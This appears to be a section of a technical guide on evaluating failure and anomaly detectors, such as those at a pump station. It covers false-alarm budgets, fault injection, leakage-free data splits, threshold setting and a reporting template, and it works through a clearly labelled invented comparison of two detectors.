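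A plant can reduce false shutdowns by requiring sensors to agree. Suppose each of three sensors gives a false signal once in ten years. If any one of them can stop the plant, there will be about three false shutdowns in ten years. If two must agree, Ye's formula gives about one in a century, assuming that a tenth of the false signals have a shared cause and that a faulty sensor takes three days to repair. Novelty detectors would gain much less, because a heatwave affects every detector at once and nearly all their false alarms could have a shared cause.

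For the pump station, the calculation is easier in alarms per year. Suppose an empty tank costs as much as 50 crew call-outs, and the detector warns early enough to prevent three of the four failures a year. Preventing those three saves the equivalent of 150 call-outs and takes three, so the station would break even at 147 false alarms a year, or nearly three a week, with 2% of alarms being real.

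This figure assumes that the crew responds to every alarm. At one false alarm a week, a crew that did so would gain the equivalent of 95 call-outs a year. A crew that matched its response rate to the share of alarms that were real, as most of the volunteers in the cry-wolf experiment did, would answer about one in 18 and gain about five. At one false alarm every two months, the first crew would gain 141 and the second 47. The break-even rate is therefore an upper limit, and the practical limit is probably much lower because false alarms reduce the crew's trust.

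## Running an evaluation from start to finish

The break-even calculation needs a failure rate, a response time and a false-alarm count from the site. The evaluator should settle the definitions before running any detector, because someone who has already seen the test failures can easily choose a threshold or a counting rule that favors one detector.

### Agree on failure, response time and budget

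The evaluator first asks the operators what counts as a failure and writes the answer as a rule that a program can check. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026) has such a rule for the Tennessee Eastman plant. The plant shuts down if the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, the reactor temperature reaches 175 °C, or the level in any of three vessels leaves its allowed range. Otherwise the episode runs for 48 hours, or until someone orders a controlled shutdown. The simulator applies these limits to the plant's true state, so a faulty sensor can't hide a failure. At the pump station, the rule could be that a tank's true water level falls below the pump intake.

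The response time depends on how the operators would respond to an alarm. In *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms*, Koshizuka and Yaguchi (2026) used data from three tokamaks, doughnut-shaped machines that hold hot plasma for fusion research. A disruption is a sudden loss of the plasma that can damage the machine. They required an alarm at least 40 milliseconds ahead, about the time the emergency system planned for the ITER tokamak takes to act. Ramping the plasma down gently takes much longer, so they also tested longer deadlines. With a deadline of 10 milliseconds, their best type of model had a precision–recall area of 0.73 to 0.76 on the hardest of the three machines. With a deadline of 300 milliseconds, its area was at most 0.50 on any machine. If the pump crew can either switch to the default rules in a minute or close a valve in 20 minutes, the evaluator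 should report a result for each response.

The false-alarm budget should be expressed as a number of alarms per day or month. Koshizuka and Yaguchi allowed an alarm on 1% of normal runs, but the runs last only seconds, so the limit amounts to about 220 alarms per 24 hours of plasma on one machine and 1,300 on another.

### Record normal operation

The normal record should come from the same version of the controller that the detector will monitor, and cover every season and periods of reduced throughput, maintenance and sensor replacement. It should also include disturbances that the controller handles well. For example, *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) includes a test on the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant with a heat disturbance that the cooling loop absorbs, to check that a diagnostic method does not flag it as a fault.

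A short record without false alarms proves little. If false alarms occur independently at an average rate of λ a day, the chance of seeing none in T days is

e^(−λT)

The chance of seeing no false alarms in T days is 5% when λT is about 3, where λ is the true number of false alarms a day. So after T days without a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 3/T a day (the upper end of a 95% interval). Statisticians call this the rule of three.

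| Days without a false alarm | Rate the record still allows |
| --- | --- |
| 30 | One every 10 days |
| 90 | One a month |
| 365 | One every four months |
| 1,095 | One a year |

The rule also applies to counts of trials. *Sample Size for Pilot Studies and Precision Driven Experiments* (2017) starts from the chance of seeing no event in N trials, (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance of an event in each trial. This leads to an upper limit on p of about 3/N. A detector that catches all 20 test failures could still miss about 14% of future ones. The 3/N shortcut gives 15%, but *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it only for samples above 30.

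Medical researchers have warned about this mistake for decades. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) traces the warning to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no events does not mean the risk is zero. The same mistake is possible in alarm tests. The test data for Alcator C-Mod, one of the three tokamaks, contain only about seven minutes of normal plasma, so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 630 per 24 hours.

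The rule assumes that the conditions stay the same. Thirty clean days in spring say nothing about the first frost.

### Collect failures, live where the controller would react

There are usually too few real failures, so the evaluator has to create some. The easiest way is to add a fault to a recording of normal operation. Mittag and colleagues consider this faithful when the fault changes only the recorded readings, and run the fault live when it changes how the controller and its environment interact. With recordings, every detector receives the same data, so differences between detectors' results can't come from the controller reacting differently.

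This rule needs to be stricter for sensors that the controller reads. Mittag and colleagues added noise and delays to recordings from the lunar lander, whose controller uses all eight readings. On a real lander, the controller would have acted on the bad readings.

*Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) describes how a sensor fault affects a closed loop. An electrolyzer splits water with an electric current. If the current sensor is faulty and the controller does not account for the fault, the controller brings the measured current to its target, but the true current settles at a different value.

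Suppose a controller keeps the pressure at a pump station at 4.0 bar, and the pressure sensor starts reading 0.3 bar too high. If the evaluator adds this fault to a recording, the reading jumps to 4.3 bar and stays there, and a simple limit alarm catches it. In a live run, the controller slows the pumps until the sensor reads 4.0 bar again, with the true pressure at 3.7 bar. The jump soon disappears, and the only remaining evidence is in the pump commands and the flow. The recording therefore makes the fault look far easier to detect than it is in a live run.

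| Fault | Recording with the fault added | Live run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise, dropout or drift in a sensor that only the detector reads | Enough | Not needed |
| The same in a sensor that the controller reads | Useful for testing the code | Needed |
| Stuck pump, leak, burst main, clogged filter | Misleading | Needed |
| Any fault, if the aim is to test the response to the alarm | Can't show the outcome | Needed |

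A live run does not have to damage anything. *Nonlinear Fault Tolerant Control of Wind Turbine Pitch Systems* (2026) used a test rig for the mechanism that turns the blades, but most common faults could not be reproduced on it. To create a sensor fault, the engineers altered the measurement before it went back to the controller, and the effect on the rig was similar to the effect in simulation. For other faults, a simulator is usually the only option. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection* (2025), on car software, also runs the simulator without a fault and uses this "golden run" as the reference. The evaluator can use such a run for the same-time clean comparison. Starting each fault at a random time keeps a detector from scoring well by tracking elapsed time.

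Evaluators who have only recordings should present their results as provisional. A similar problem arises in ranking self-driving programs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that rankings from recorded drives can reverse in simulators where the program's actions affect what happens next.

### Split the data and set the threshold

Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues (2026), in *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets*, reviewed 18 studies covering 83 datasets, most of them for detecting attacks on industrial control systems or connected devices. They found that only 15.7% of the datasets came from systems in actual operation. By their count, seven of the 18 studies address data splitting well, two address how to set thresholds, two report enough for others to reproduce the results, and none reports a test on streaming data. Most of the 18 are surveys, so these counts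 are only indirect evidence about papers that introduce detectors.

A common mistake is to assign individual readings to the training and test sets at random. Neighboring readings are nearly identical. With a random 80/20 split, 96% of test readings have at least one direct neighbor in the training set, so the test partly measures memorization.

An evaluator can measure how much this inflates a score by testing the same model on both kinds of split. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026) does this with network traffic. One split keeps each recording entirely in either the training set or the test set, while the other allows records from the same recording to appear in both. A higher score on the second split is a sign of leakage.

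For the pump station, a safe procedure is:

1. Divide the normal record by date into a part for fitting, a part for setting the threshold and a part for testing.
2. Leave a gap at each boundary at least as long as the detector's longest window, so that no window spans two parts.
3. Calculate averages and scaling factors from the fitting part only.
4. Choose settings and the threshold on the second part, and then freeze them.
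5. Run the test part once.

Splitting the record by date can put summer in the fitting data and winter in the test data. If the record covers several years, the evaluator can repeat the test, each time fitting on a longer period and testing on the months that follow. If it covers less than a year, the report should list the seasons that the test left out. Any failures the evaluator uses to choose settings must be different from those in the test.

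The threshold should be the lowest that stays within the false-alarm budget on the second part. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori et al., 2026) uses this rule for monitors that warn when a language model is about to fall into endless repetition. If an evaluator sets the threshold on the test part instead, the false-alarm count there will match the budget automatically, so it provides no evidence that the threshold will keep false alarms within budget on later data.

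Even a correctly set threshold can be unreliable if it rests on few alarms. On the DIII-D tokamak, Koshizuka and Yaguchi had 664 normal runs for setting the threshold, so a 1% limit on false alarms depended on six or seven of them. They trained their best model three times. The precision–recall area at the deadline, which doesn't depend on a threshold, ranged from 0.77 to 0.87, but F1 at the chosen threshold was 0.10, 0.44 and 0.61. Some of that spread came from the choice of runs used to set the threshold. When they kept the trained models and resampled those runs, the average F1 still varied between about 0.29 and 0.53.

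At the pump station, a budget of one false alarm a day allows 60 alarms in the 60 days of data used to set the threshold, and chance typically changes that count by about 13%. A budget of one a month allows only two alarms, so the true rate could easily be several times the target.

### Replay the test and log the alarms

The evaluator then feeds the test data to the detector one reading at a time, in order, with any gaps and delays left in. An alarm is timed from when the detector finishes computing the score. Old readings can also reduce the lead time. In the database Koshizuka and Yaguchi used, EAST, one of the tokamaks they studied, has signals recorded every 100 milliseconds. The latest measurement could therefore be up to 100 milliseconds old, longer than the 40-millisecond deadline.

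For each failure, the log should record the onset, the first alarm, the time the alarm cleared, the last moment when a warning would still have been useful, and the failure itself. It should also mark any period when the detector gave no score.

Counting rules differ between studies, so the report has to state which one it uses. *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) counts one false alarm per uninterrupted stretch of alarm, however long, and treats a failure as missed if the alarm clears before the failure. *Early warning of road icing from antecedent meteorological conditions* (2026) counts a false alarm at every half-hourly check, so a false alarm lasting three hours counts about six times. With a check every 30 seconds, it would count about 360 times. A pump crew goes out once per stretch, so for pumps it is better to count one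 alarm per stretch and also report the share of time in alarm.

For comparison, the evaluator runs the plant's own limit alarm, a clock and random alarms through the same code with the same budget. The random alarms matter because they succeed more often when a fault takes longer to become a failure. At 0.9 false alarms a day, a random alarm would fall in a 40-minute warning window about 2.5% of the time and in a 24-hour window about 59% of the time.

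### An invented example with two detectors

*All figures in this example are invented.* An evaluator at a pump station tests two detectors on 20 live failure episodes and 60 normal days. The crew needs 20 minutes to respond, and each fault takes about an hour to empty the tank. Operators accept one false alarm a day, which is generous because people quickly stop trusting alarms. The evaluator also tightens the limits on the station's existing pressure alarm until it uses most of the same false-alarm budget.

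| | Detector A | Detector B | Limit alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC, per reading | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Failures with an alarm, of 20 | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Timely alarms, of 20 | 4 | 13 | 7 |
| Timely detection rate (95% interval) | 20% (8 to 42) | 65% (43 to 82) | 35% (18 to 57) |
| False alarms in 60 days | 48 | 54 | 55 |

The intervals use Wilson's method, which *Pulse waveform morphology encodes haemodynamic signatures of impending stroke* (2026) also uses for the share of patients with a false alert. For k successes in n trials, the interval runs between

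[k + 1.92 ± 1.96 × √(k(n − k)/n + 0.96)] / (n + 3.84)

Detector A has the higher AUROC and catches more failures, but 14 of its 18 correct alarms come too late for the crew to act. It also raises slightly fewer false alarms, 48 against 54, but that difference is well within chance.

The evaluator tested both detectors on the same 20 episodes, so their results can be compared episode by episode. If B was timely in all four episodes where A was, B alone was timely in nine and A alone in none. Equally good detectors would produce a split at least that uneven about 0.4% of the time. If A and B were never timely in the same episode, the split is 13 to 4 and the chance is about 5%. So B is probably better than A. B's lead over the limit alarm is less certain, since the corresponding chances are about 3% and 26%. *Event-Based Early Warning of Vineyard Disease Risk from Environmental Time Series*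 (2026) similarly warns that a difference of one event does not show that one model is better.

Detector A can have the higher AUROC even though its score crosses the alarm threshold only near the failure. Suppose the threshold is 10. Normal scores are mostly around 1, but short spikes reach 10 about once a day. In a typical episode, A scores about 3 for the first 40 minutes, higher than 92.5% of normal scores. In the last 20 minutes its score rises to 30, higher than all normal scores. The AUROC for the episode is (40 × 0.925 + 20 × 1) / 60 = 0.95, but the alarm comes only in the last 20 minutes.

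B does not respond to five of the faults, so its AUROC on them is 0.5. On the other fifteen it averages 0.967, because it reacts soon after onset. Its average over all twenty is 0.85.

A detector that watches only the variables the controller holds steady would behave like A, because the controller hides the early signs, as on the pilot distillation plants. When Vyas and Mercangöz made the cooling water 3 K warmer in their simulated plant, the column pressure moved by at most 0.011 bar, while the cooling valve went from about 60% to 69% open. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) describes a slower example in a simulated reactor, where deposits reduce the cooling. The controller compensates by opening the valve further, and loses control of the temperature only once the valve can't open any more.

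De Negri and colleagues found a similar gap in real monitors, although for language models instead of equipment. They trained monitors on the signals at different layers of one model. AUROC was above 0.96 at every layer, but the best layer's monitor flagged seven times as much of the text just before the onset as the worst layer's. A rule that only checked whether a response had reached its length limit also had a nearly perfect AUROC, though it could never give a warning. Among 27 monitors, ranking by AUROC on validation data agreed only weakly with ranking by early warning on test data (Kendall's coefficient 0.33), while ranking by early warning on both gave 0.94. An evaluator who wants early warnings should therefore choose detectors by early warning on validation failures.

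With one real failure a month, A would raise about 24 false alarms a month and B about 27. About 1 in 120 of A's alarms would be timely, compared with 1 in 43 of B's. If the crew answers every alarm, B is worth acting on only if an empty tank costs more than about 43 call-outs. Even B would probably lose the crew's trust at this rate, so the evaluator should test it again with a much smaller false-alarm budget.

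### A one-page reporting template

The template reports warnings at several response times because a single figure would not show a sharp drop between them. *BATON* (2026), a driving benchmark for predicting when control passes between the driver and the car's automation, uses this format. On one of its tasks, a model caught 28% of the handovers at one false alarm per hour of driving, but only 12% with at least three seconds' warning.

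The template uses AUROC only as a check before the main test. A value near 0.5 can show that a detector does not respond to a type of fault, but AUROC should not be used to choose between detectors that pass. An evaluator who wants a threshold-free ranking can follow Koshizuka and Yaguchi and compare runs using only the scores available by the deadline, representing each normal run by its highest score. In the example, A would then lose its lead, because its typical score of 3 before the deadline is lower than the highest score on almost any normal day.

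The entries below are for detector B and are also invented.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Controller and detector | Version of each, and the signals the detector reads, including pump commands |
| Failure | True tank level below the pump intake |
| Response and time needed | Crew closes a valve, 20 minutes |
| Normal data | 12 months for fitting, 60 days for the threshold, 60 days for testing, in date order |
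| Failure episodes | 20 live runs in a simulator, random onsets, none used for choosing settings |
| False-alarm budget | One a day, each uninterrupted stretch counted once |
| Threshold | Lowest value within the budget on the threshold data, frozen before the test |
| Timely detection rate | 13 of 20 at 20 minutes (43% to 82%); 14 of 20 at 10 minutes; 5 of 20 at 40 minutes |
| Other failures | 2 late alarms, 5 missed |
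| False alarms | 54 in 60 days, or 0.9 a day (0.7 to 1.2); in alarm 2% of the time |
| Comparisons at a similar false-alarm rate | Limit alarm 7 of 20 timely; clock 1 of 20; random alarms about 0.5 of 20 expected |
| Timely share of alarms | About 1 in 43 at one failure a month |
| Break-even | An empty tank must cost more than about 43 call-outs |
| AUROC, for screening only | 0.85 per reading overall; 0.5 on five faults, which the detector does not respond to |
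| Not tested | Seasons missing from the test days, faults in real equipment, the crew's actual response to alarms |
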